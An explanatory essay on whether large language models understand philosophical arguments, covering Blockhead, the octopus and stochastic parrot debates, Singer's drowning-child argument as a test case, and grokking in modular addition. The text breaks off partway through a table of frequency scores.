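# Do language models understand philosophical arguments? Stochastic parrots, grokking and the evidence

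## Next-token prediction, understanding, and what grasping an argument requires

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in small pieces, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they can summarise a philosophical argument, raise objections to it and draft a reply in fluent prose. Researchers disagree about whether the models understand the arguments they handle. Some hold that a model only stitches together the wording of other people's texts, and call it a "stochastic parrot"; others hold that training can give a model some internal grasp of the subject it writes about. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* that Descartes thought a machine might utter words but could never give an apt answer to whatever anyone said in its presence.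 Language models now come close to doing that, so the dispute has shifted to what such answers would prove.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a large system of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths, called weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given any sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability of each possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be".

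During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty called the loss. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token. If that token is "be", a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over text that often runs to trillions of words. The result, called a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample prompts with good responses and then on human rankings of competing responses, so a chatbot's weights reflect a good deal more than next-token prediction.

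To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and computes the next one from the longer text. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out reasoning before its answer, is useful because each written step becomes input for the steps that follow. These steps are still output, so a fluent chain of reasoning needs the same scrutiny as a fluent answer.

Some critics conclude from this that a model merely predicts the next word and therefore cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. Critics who make it ignore the later training and mistake the task that shaped a system for a full account of how the system now works. The simplest way to predict text is to count. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a program can tally how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best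 pet is a" and predict accordingly. Counting lowers the loss, but most long sequences of words occur once or never. A network would predict those better by keeping track of what the passage is about and what its author has already ruled out. Training favours whatever mechanism predicts well, sophisticated or not. A low loss therefore doesn't prove understanding, and researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which mechanism it uses.

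### Memorised answers, general methods and the inside of a network

Two imaginary programs in Chen, Grimm and colleagues' *Machine understanding* (2026) illustrate the contrast. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP consults a table of measured distances, while EQUATION computes the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. On a hypothetical test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula leaves out air resistance. But if the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP can't give a distance for 2.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION gives about 31 metres.

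LOOK-UP has memorised and EQUATION generalises, yet a test score alone would have ranked LOOK-UP higher. Researchers therefore test networks on held-out data, examples that they keep out of training, but these may still closely resemble the training examples. A harder test uses out-of-distribution cases, which differ in kind from the training examples, such as a fall on the Moon, where g is about a sixth of its value on Earth. A program that had only learned to fill the gaps between Earth measurements would go wrong there, while EQUATION needs just a new value for g. According to Millière and Buckner, the more careful sceptics about language models hold that models are good at filling gaps between familiar cases and unreliable beyond them. The sceptics can point to models whose success collapses after a superficial change in the wording of a task. A high score can also mislead because test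 questions may have leaked into the training text, or because some shallow cue may happen to go with the right answers. A poor score can come from an incidental difficulty that has little to do with the ability under test.

Besides behaviour, researchers can study a network's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be "are", since the subject is "keys", but a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "is". If the network's activity shifts in one particular direction whenever the subject is plural, whatever noun is next to the verb, that direction is a feature. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that receives only the internal activity and classifies the subject as singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information,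 but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers intervene by altering the activity and observing how the output changes. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about grammatical number made a model worse at agreement. The part of the network that carries out the whole process, from registering the plural subject to raising the probability of "are", is a circuit, and researchers have identified circuits for agreement in language models. They have also found that models whose training text always had subject and verb side by side can still make them agree across many intervening words, which is hard to explain by memorised phrases.

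Features can represent more complex things than grammatical number. Beckmann and Queloz discuss one in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. But the feature represents an object, not how the parts of an argument support one another.

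### What philosophers mean by understanding

Most philosophical accounts of understanding begin with relations of this sort. Jonathan Kvanvig, in a passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), describes understanding as a grasp of "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". Someone could know many separate facts about the American Civil War without grasping how they connect. Stephen Grimm, a co-author of *Machine understanding*, says that grasping means being able to anticipate how a change in one part of a system would lead, or fail to lead, to changes in other parts. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an engine she has never seen before.

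Alison Hills has given a more detailed account of understanding why something is so. Her example in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015) is that giving money to charity is good (call this p) because it helps people in great need (q). Let p′ and q′ be a similar case with its own reason, for instance that giving to a badly run charity does little good because little of the money reaches anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists the six abilities that Hills requires:

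- to follow someone else's explanation of why p;
- to explain p in one's own words;
- to draw the conclusion p, or probably p, from q;
- to draw the conclusion p′, or probably p′, from q′;
- to give q as the explanation when told that p;
- to give q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

Hills treats all six abilities as necessary, but allows that people have them to different degrees and concedes that some cases may require others. The ability to judge a similar case is especially important. Someone who accepts on a friend's word that charity is good because it helps the needy has the right belief and the right reason, yet may have no idea what to say about a badly run charity. The same worry applies to language models, since their training text is full of other people's reasons.

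Some philosophers doubt that understanding consists in abilities. Christoph Kelp imagines an omniscient being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but never draws an inference. It seems to understand everything without doing anything. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities and that understanding requires no special ones. Even if they are right about what understanding is, abilities remain good evidence of it in anyone who can answer questions. The feeling of understanding is much poorer evidence. Many people are sure they know how pedals drive a bicycle until they try to explain it, and a reader's impression that a polished paragraph came from understanding deserves similar caution.

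### Blockhead

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even a machine displaying every one of these abilities would not settle the matter. He was arguing against the view that being intelligent means being disposed to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His counterexample, which later writers nicknamed Blockhead, is a machine built for typed conversations lasting an hour. Only finitely many strings of text fit into an hour, so programmers could in principle write down and store every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever a judge types something, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has, and prints the next line. It always replies sensibly, but the programmers did all the thinking. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

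Block allowed that an intelligent system could process information differently from us. He imagined Martians who behave as we do but whose psychology differs from ours as one engineer's design differs from another's, and he thought it chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Blockhead seems to lack intelligence because nothing in it connects a reason with a conclusion, or one conversation with the next. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

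Language models are not literally Blockheads. They memorise some passages word for word, but they can store only a limited amount and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, as Millière and Buckner point out. A model could still do something close to look-up on familiar material and do something else, or fail, on the rest. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, gives another reason not to borrow tests from psychology too freely. When a child passes a test, we already have good grounds to think that the child's brain works much like an adult's, and those grounds support the conclusion that the child is reasoning. We have no such grounds for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Grzankowski compares the case with Clever Hans, a horse that knew no arithmetic but tapped out correct answers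 to sums by reading his handler's unintended cues.

### Meaning, structure and experience

People who argue about whether a model "understands" often mean different things by the word. Some ask whether its words have meaning, such as whether "pond" in its output refers to ponds when the model may have been trained only on text. Chen and colleagues link this to a system's history, because on some theories a word refers to a thing through a causal chain leading back to it. Others ask whether the model captures the structure of a subject, so that it can work out what depends on what. EQUATION captures the structure of a falling body's motion without needing to understand its symbols. Still others ask whether the model has experiences. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, but we can judge a model's grasp of arguments without answering this question, just as a tutor can mark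 an essay on Kant without knowing how it felt to write it.

### Grasping an argument: the drowning child

Hills's list needs some adjustment to fit philosophical arguments. On her account nobody can understand why p if p is false, but a person can grasp an argument and still reject it, and philosophers seldom agree on whether the conclusion of an interesting argument is true. A definition of grasping an argument should therefore leave the truth of the conclusion open. Grasping an argument can consist of four abilities: restating it, judging whether the conclusion follows from the premises, locating the premise that an objection attacks, and saying what changes when a detail changes. The third has no direct counterpart in Hills, but much of philosophy consists of objections, and a person can do little with an objection without knowing what it attacks.

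Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, which he wrote in 1971 with the emergency in Bengal in mind, supplies a good test case. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though he will muddy his clothes. Singer uses the case to support a general principle, which he applies to famine relief. A *Study Guide* to the essay divides the argument into four premises, roughly these:

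1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. Well-off people can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money to aid agencies.
3. They can do so by giving up luxuries, without sacrificing anything morally significant.
4. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
5. Therefore, well-off people ought to give this money.

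"Singer thinks we should be more generous" is a poor restatement, because generosity suggests something optional and Singer claims that failing to give is wrong. A good restatement also makes clear that the pond example is meant to persuade readers to accept premise 4.

The conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not they are true. If a well-off person could make a gift instead of buying a luxury, premises 1 and 2 imply that the gift would prevent something very bad, premise 3 implies that she would sacrifice nothing morally significant, and premise 4 implies that she therefore ought to give. Without premise 3, the conclusion would not follow, since the gift might require her to sacrifice something morally significant. The premises also don't support a duty to give until one is as poor as the people one helps, because premise 4 stops applying once a gift requires a morally significant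 sacrifice.

An objector who says that aid seldom reaches the hungry denies premise 2. One who says that she needs the money for her daughter's medicine denies premise 3 in her own case, and one who says that we owe strangers help only in emergencies denies premise 4. The repeatability objection, which the *Study Guide* lists, is harder to classify. The child in the pond needs rescuing once, whereas the need for aid never ends, and a man who had to pull out a child every hour would have no life of his own. This might be an objection to premise 3, since small sacrifices add up to a large one, or a doubt about whether a single rescue can support a principle as broad as premise 4. Someone who grasps the argument can see both readings and explain, for each, what Singer would have to give up if it were right.

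The man still has a duty to rescue the child if the child is a thousand miles away, as long as the rescue would do no more than muddy his clothes, because premise 4 contains no condition about distance. He also still has the duty if twenty bystanders do nothing. If the pond is deep and he cannot swim, he may die in the rescue, and premise 4 no longer applies. If the rescue would make him break a promise to meet a friend, premise 4, as worded, does not require him to wade in, because a broken promise has some moral significance. But Singer also defends a stronger principle, that we must prevent something bad unless we would sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. This principle requires the rescue, because missing a meeting is much less important than a child's death.

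In a language model, some of these abilities are stronger evidence of understanding than others. A model's training text very probably contains many summaries of Singer's classic essay and the standard objections to it, so the model could supply either by something close to look-up. It has much less to retrieve when asked about the broken promise or, better still, about a complication that no author has yet discussed.

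## The octopus and the stochastic parrot: can text alone teach meaning?

A model might judge a new complication about the drowning child correctly without knowing what a child or a pond is. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot know such things. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute had begun two years earlier with a blog post and a long exchange on Twitter. Bender and Koller's paper gave sceptics their standard argument, illustrated with a story about an octopus.

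### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. They type messages to each other on telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, connected by an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. He is extremely intelligent and good at finding statistical patterns, but he knows no English and cannot see either island. In time he learns to predict very accurately how B will reply to A. He also notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts and may guess that he can swap one for another. But he has never seen a rope or a coconut, and could not pick one out from a row of objects.

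One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. He copes with small talk, because a chatty reply only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O cannot build one, since he does not know what the words stand for. He recalls that B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so he sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Later an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O has nothing useful to tell her, and if she survived, she would realize that she was not talking to B. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

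The story relies on a particular definition of meaning. Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent that the listener open a window. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Listeners do this partly through the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across contexts, and partly by guessing what the speaker has in mind. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to infer that this means putting a hand inside the coat. O sees a great many expressions but none of the intents paired with them.

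The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. A system cannot learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning.
5. A system that has not learned meaning will sooner or later reply in ways that a speaker who understood would not.
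6. Therefore, a sufficiently sensitive test will expose a language model.

Statement 6 is a prediction about behaviour, and this separates the octopus from John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese answering Chinese questions by looking up rules in a library of books. He supposed that the answers were perfect and denied that anything in the room understood them. Bender and Koller think that a system trained only on form could not keep giving such answers. *You Are Not a Parrot*, a short reply to a magazine article about Bender, overlooks this difference. It treats the octopus as a version of the Chinese Room and accuses both of begging the question, on the ground that human thought, if it takes place in a neural network, is also probabilistic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made much the same point in a 2022 tweet, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r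 u". But Bender and Koller don't object to neural networks or probabilities. Their argument relies on A having handled coconuts, which she has done even if her brain is probabilistic.

### The 2021 paper and what its authors say now

A year after the octopus paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the parrot in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training data, guided by how likely the pieces are to occur together but "without any reference to meaning". They call such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means involving chance. They also deny that a model's text is based on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. On their view, the text seems meaningful because readers bring their own command of language to it.

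Most of the paper is about other problems with large language models. Bender and colleagues warn that ever larger models harm the environment and are expensive, and that marginalised communities are hurt most by both, though they are least likely to benefit. They also warn that the training datasets are too large to document properly, overrepresent dominant viewpoints and contain harmful biases. They recommend weighing the environmental harm and expense before building anything, choosing and documenting data carefully, and pursuing research that does not depend on greater size. These concerns would apply even to a model that understood Singer perfectly, because it would still use electricity and could still have learned prejudices from its data.

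Bender and Margaret Mitchell both returned to the phrase in 2026, Bender in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* and Mitchell in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. Mitchell had signed the 2021 paper with the pseudonym Shmargaret Shmitchell. Her title fits the 2021 definition, which covers language models and not AI in general. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) denies that "AI" names a coherent set of technologies, since people apply the term to chess programs, protein prediction and text generators.

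Bender now offers a rival hypothesis about language models, that they model how word forms are distributed in text and repeatedly output likely next words, while the people testing them interpret the result as reasoning. She adds that a good score on a finite set of questions does not establish an ability unless someone can explain how the system gets the answers right. Her hypothesis is more modest than the position she and Koller took in 2020, that text alone could not teach a system meaning even in principle. Evidence about how a network works can count against the newer hypothesis.

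Bender has also made a much stronger claim. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false. Unlike a Magic 8 Ball, models do better on easy questions than on hard ones, and they can now produce new mathematical proofs that pass a computer's check. She may have meant only that training a model to predict the next token does not train it to tell the truth. That fairly describes the first stage of training, but developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers and reward the correct ones.

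Her recent advice on vocabulary is easier to accept. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing systems by what people build and use them to do. A philosopher would then report that she used a chatbot to generate objections, not that the chatbot objected. This wording doesn't prejudge whether the chatbot understands, though it leaves that question open.

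### Meaning as conceptual role

Some critics reject premise 1, that meaning relates language to something outside it. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning arises largely from conceptual role, the part a concept plays among other concepts. Someone with the concept of a grandmother will infer that a grandmother has a child who is also a parent, that she is older than her grandchildren and that she need not have grey hair. On this view, whether a model captures meaning depends on whether its internal states relate to one another in similar ways. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, but that researchers have to examine the internal states to find out, not just the training data or the training task.

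Bender and Koller anticipated this objection. They accept that a system can learn relations among forms, such as grammatical structure and similarity of meaning, from text alone. But they think calling these relations "meaning" leaves out the purpose of language, which is to convey intents to other people. Their definition also covers words like "unicorn", which refer to nothing real, because it allows intents about imaginary worlds.

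"Left" and "right" are a harder case for Piantadosi and Hill. Someone could learn from text alone that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with the right hand and that the heart lies slightly to the left, but might still not know which hand to raise when asked for the left one. Conceptual role therefore seems to leave out part of what these words mean. But the missing part would hardly matter in reasoning about whether left-handed people are treated unfairly.

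Conceptual role is most plausible as an account of meaning for logical words. To understand "and" is, roughly, to be ready to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold", and to infer the combined claim from its two halves. A learner doesn't have to encounter an object called "and". "If", "all", "unless" and "therefore" are similar. So Premise 1 is weakest for the words that matter most in judging whether Singer's conclusion follows.

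### Borrowed reference

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that reference connects words to the world, but argue that a speaker need not make this connection personally. They draw on a tradition that Saul Kripke did much to establish. In one of Kripke's examples, a man has heard of Richard Feynman and can say only that he is a physicist or something of the kind. That description fits thousands of people, but the man still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because it reached him through a chain of speakers that began with people who knew Feynman. A language model also gets its words from a community that uses them to refer. If that is enough for reference, the conclusion could be false even if premise 3 is true, because a model could use words that refer without having learned from its data what they refer to.

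Defenders of the octopus argument can answer with another part of Kripke's account. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. To continue the chain, a speaker has to intend to use the name as others use it, and whether a model has any such intention is part of the dispute. A supporter of borrowed reference could reply that this requirement is easy to meet, and that a model meets it well enough by consistently using "Napoleon" as historians do.

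This dispute has limited bearing on whether a model understands arguments. Kripke's man refers to Feynman without understanding any physics. EQUATION gets falling distances roughly right, although its symbols may not refer to anything. So a model might misunderstand Singer's argument even if its words refer. It might also track how the premises support the conclusion without its words referring to anything.

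### Images and human ratings

Premise 2, that the training data contain only forms, was true of many models in 2020 but is not true of most chatbots in 2026, because developers now add human ratings of answers and many also train on images. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that the parrot phrase referred to base models, which behave quite differently from ChatGPT or Gemini.

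Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they accept that a system could learn meaning from form plus other data, as far as those data reflect what speakers intend. In one of their examples, a system is trained on English text and a separate pile of photographs, with nothing to link the two. It could not answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?", which they say a system that had learned the meaning of English could do. Models trained on pictures together with their captions now answer many questions of this kind. The objection that a digital picture is only another string of numbers goes well beyond the original argument, and a similar objection would apply to human sight, since light reaching the eye also ends up as electrical signals.

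Salvaggio's (2026) *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the parrot passage, defends the passage against the related reply that a chatbot can now look up whether a train has left. The chatbot receives the state of the train as more text, so Salvaggio thinks little changes at the level of meaning. The example shows how much depends on the definition of meaning. The chatbot doesn't have direct contact with the train, but neither does a passenger at home who reads the same timetable. The passenger has been on trains before, and a defender of the passage has to explain why that experience makes such a difference.

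Human ratings provide a different sort of evidence, because a rater who prefers one answer to another gives some indication of what kind of answer was wanted. Bender and Koller mention dialogues annotated for success as a possible source of grounding. Of the three denials, Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept that a model's text rests on no picture of the reader, because a whole industry adjusts these systems to an imagined reader. But ratings may ground a model in what readers like without improving its arguments, since a rater can reward an answer for sounding learned. If raters with no training in philosophy prefer a confident objection that misses Singer's premise, training on their ratings will teach the model to write more objections like it.

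Bender and Koller also cite research in which Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and other work in which infants learned Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from broadcasts. They conclude that children need interaction, and that we should not expect machines to learn from form alone. But German television shows pictures along with speech, so those children had some grounding and still learned no German. Language models, however, do learn the forms of a language without any interaction. The research is good evidence about how children learn, but weak evidence about what a very different learner could learn from text.

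### What one side of a relation can reveal

The patterns in text carry traces of what people see, want and believe, because those things shape what people write. Premise 3 looks almost like a truth of logic, since no one could work out who is married to whom from a list of wives. Whether it holds for text, though, depends on how much a learner can recover from those traces.

Bender and Koller test the premise on the programming language Java. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with no examples of what any program does when it runs. If asked to run a program, the model would have no basis for working out the output. Colleagues pointed out that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but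 only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

It is not clear why the extra equipment is necessary. Suppose a file defines a function that doubles a number and adds one, and a later test checks that it turns 7 into 15. Predicting the "15" correctly lowers the model's loss. With enough functions and tests, working out the answer lowers the loss more than guessing from the surrounding words, so next-token prediction itself favours a network that computes what the code does. Ordinary prose contains something comparable. Detective stories name the culprit, recipes describe what happens if the oven is too hot, and philosophy papers state an objection and then the reply. The octopus still never sees a coconut, but he can check some of his guesses about how things depend on one another.

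Bender and Koller also consider whether O could produce sensible replies forever without learning meaning. They answer that people constantly have new things to communicate, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that O could only look up replies if it hadn't learned meaning, a mistake that resembles the redescription fallacy. EQUATION is one short formula, yet it covers infinitely many times of fall. A network could likewise find a compact method that works for new cases. Researchers have found evidence of this in at least one simple setting, where a model trained only on the moves of a board game had an internal record of the board.

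The bear example is now weak evidence for either side. A current chatbot will suggest sharpening the longest stick and backing away slowly. A defender of the octopus argument can fairly reply that people have written a lot about bears, whereas O had only two islanders' chat to learn from. But Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text doesn't matter, and they let O listen for as long as he likes. If a model keeps giving useful answers to problems that nobody has written about, their prediction fails.

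Bender and Koller could keep their conclusion about meaning and drop the prediction. They come close to this when they discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without matching sentences. If such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, they write, it would seem to contradict their argument, but one might instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who responds to every success this way can never be refuted. The octopus argument would then be another version of the Chinese Room, and a system's performance would no longer be evidence about whether it understands.

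### Four readings of "parrot"

People who call a model a stochastic parrot may mean several different things. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* describes the argument as a cluster of claims, some true of earlier systems but now refuted, some still open, and some impossible to test. Four readings bear on whether models understand philosophical arguments, and different evidence counts against each.

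The crudest version of the parrot claim is that models copy their training text. Researchers can test this by searching that text for a model's output. Models write new sentences as well as memorised ones, so copying cannot explain everything they write. A weaker claim is that models only recombine pieces they have seen. If the pieces are single words, this is true of nearly every sentence people write. The claim is interesting only if the pieces are long, such as whole stock objections to Singer, and researchers can test that version with a search too.

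Another reading is that models rely on shallow statistics, meaning surface cues that happen to go with the right answer. Bender and Koller cite the case of BERT, a Google model that did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension. Researchers then added altered examples that negated one part of the originals, so that the telltale words no longer favoured either answer, and BERT's performance fell to chance. This is strong evidence about BERT on that test, but weak evidence about a later model on a different one. Good performance after the same kind of change would count against this reading, as would an intervention on a network's activity showing that its answers depend on the structure of the problem.

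A third group of critics holds that a model's words do not refer to anything. Which evidence could count against this view depends on the critics' theory of reference. If reference requires perceptual contact, training on images or through a robot's sensors is relevant. If reference comes from a community of speakers, the history of the model's words is relevant and its test scores hardly matter. An experiment alone cannot show which theory is correct.

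The remaining claim is that there is no communicative intent behind the text. Salvaggio describes stochastic parrots as "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability". On this account, a chatbot's text carries the intentions of the company that built it and the user who prompted it. Evidence could bear on a modest version of the claim. Suppose researchers found activity inside a model that represented what a reader believes, and altering this activity changed which misunderstandings the model's explanation addressed. This would be a reason to think something in the model adapts its text to have a particular effect on the reader. It would not persuade critics who think intention requires consciousness or desire, but they should explain what evidence would. Accountability is a separate matter, because a company can be answerable for a chatbot's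 advice whether or not the chatbot intends anything.

Reliance on shallow statistics threatens the four abilities that make up grasping an argument more than a lack of communicative intent does. A model that relied on surface cues would misjudge whether Singer's conclusion follows once someone reworded the argument. Lacking communicative intent might not stop a model from judging correctly, just as a chess program can find a good move without wanting to win.

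### "Valid" and "obligation"

The octopus story is about coconuts, ropes and bears, but philosophical arguments also depend on words like "valid" and "obligation". People can't learn these by having someone point at an example, and learn them largely through other words. Bender and Koller's argument is therefore weaker for some abstract words than for "coconut", although it does allow for abstract subjects. On their account, speakers can have intents about bank accounts, computer file systems or a purely hypothetical world, and these still lie outside language.

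The octopus argument is weakest for the word "valid". An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while all its premises are true. Text contains no coconuts, but it does contain arguments, so a model's training data include both the word "valid" and the things it applies to. Many of these arguments appear beside a textbook's verdict on them. Judging some arguments also requires no knowledge of the world. "All fleems are gorps, and Tib is a fleem, so Tib is a gorp" is valid whatever a fleem is. A model might still learn to apply "valid" to whatever resembles a textbook example, but the fault would then be in what it learned from the text, not in its lack of contact with the world.

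"Obligation" falls in between. Much of the practice that gives the word its point is talk. People make promises, demand that others keep them, and offer or reject excuses. Text records this in great detail, including disagreements about hard cases. A model could learn from it that saving a child's life matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend, and that "I was tired" is a worse excuse than "I was in hospital". But people also learn about obligation by being let down, by feeling guilty and by seeing someone in need of help.

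An argument from the psychologist Stevan Harnad, whom Bender and Koller cite, supports their view. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because the dictionary defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. Explanations of "obligation" likewise rely on "harm" and "need", and explanations of those rely on "pain" and "hunger", which people know from experience. But the whole written record contains far more than a dictionary, which leaves out nearly everything people do with the words it defines. A model trained on that record could learn how bad people take hunger to be, what they will give up to avoid it and how they compare it with muddy clothes, which is the sort of comparison Singer's premises require. It is much less certain whether the model could also judge a kind of suffering that no one had yet described, because it would have neither human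 testimony nor experience of its own to draw on.

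## Grokking in modular addition: from memorised sums to an algorithm

It is hard to test whether a model could judge a kind of suffering no one has described, but much easier to test whether a network can do a sum it has never seen, because a sum has one right answer. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on arithmetic and examined their weights to find out how they get their answers. Many of these networks memorised answers at first and switched to a general method much later in training.

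### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in gaps in tables that give the result of one operation on every pair of inputs, as a multiplication table does. Most of the operations were arithmetic modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96, as a clock starts again after 12. Others combined two rearrangements of five objects. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbol for 12 showed that it comes after 11. The network had to learn this from the filled-in part of the table.

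Their best-known example is division modulo 97. In this arithmetic 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which is 1 more than 97. Power and colleagues trained the network on half of the table, about 4,700 equations, and held out the rest. After fewer than 1,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, the network got nearly all the training equations right. On the held-out half it still did no better than chance, and it improved very little there until about 100,000 steps. If training had stopped at 10,000 steps, the network would only have memorised its examples. After close to a million steps, it got nearly all of the held-out equations right too. Power and colleagues called this late improvement "grokking", slang for understanding something thoroughly, but the name is not evidence that the network understands anything.

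A delay this long is unusual, and Power and colleagues chose the settings of this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They found that grokking was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise in the time allowed. When the network trained on more of the table, its accuracy on training and held-out equations rose more nearly together. The wait grew quickly as the training set shrank. For one operation on rearrangements, when the network had 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 per cent. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise in the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table.

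### Adding by rotation

Power and colleagues had noticed that some of their networks arranged the numbers in a circle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a circle is for. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. After it had grokked, they analysed its weights and found that it had learned an algorithm for the task.

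In addition modulo 113, 55 + 71 equals 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and subtracting 113 leaves 13. The same answer can be found on a clock face with 113 hours, spaced about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2 degrees. The angles add up to 401.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. There is no separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same place.

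The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which give its horizontal and vertical position on the clock face. It then combines the two inputs as the standard angle-addition formulas do:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 55 the cosine and sine are −0.997 and 0.083, and for 71 they are −0.692 and −0.722. The formulas turn these into 0.750 and 0.662, the position of 13. The last step compares this position with that of every possible answer c, from 0 to 112, and gives each the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/113), where 2π is a full turn. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible cosine.

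This clock alone would work badly, because 14 is only 3.19 degrees from 13 and scores 0.998. A network converts scores into probabilities using exponentials, so the ratio between two probabilities depends on the gap between their scores. To make 13 a hundred times as probable as 14, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000, which takes very large weights.

Changing the frequency changes which wrong answers score close to the right one. At frequency k, each number sits at k times its original angle. When k is 14, neighbouring numbers are 44.6 degrees apart, and 14 scores only 0.71. But eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost exactly a full turn, so 21, which is eight away from the right answer, scores 0.998. Since 113 is prime, changing the frequency only rearranges the numbers among the same 113 positions, so some wrong answer always ends up next to the right one.

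Different frequencies have different near misses, however, so the network can add their scores together. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed relied on five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For 55 + 71, counting the five frequencies equally, some of the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
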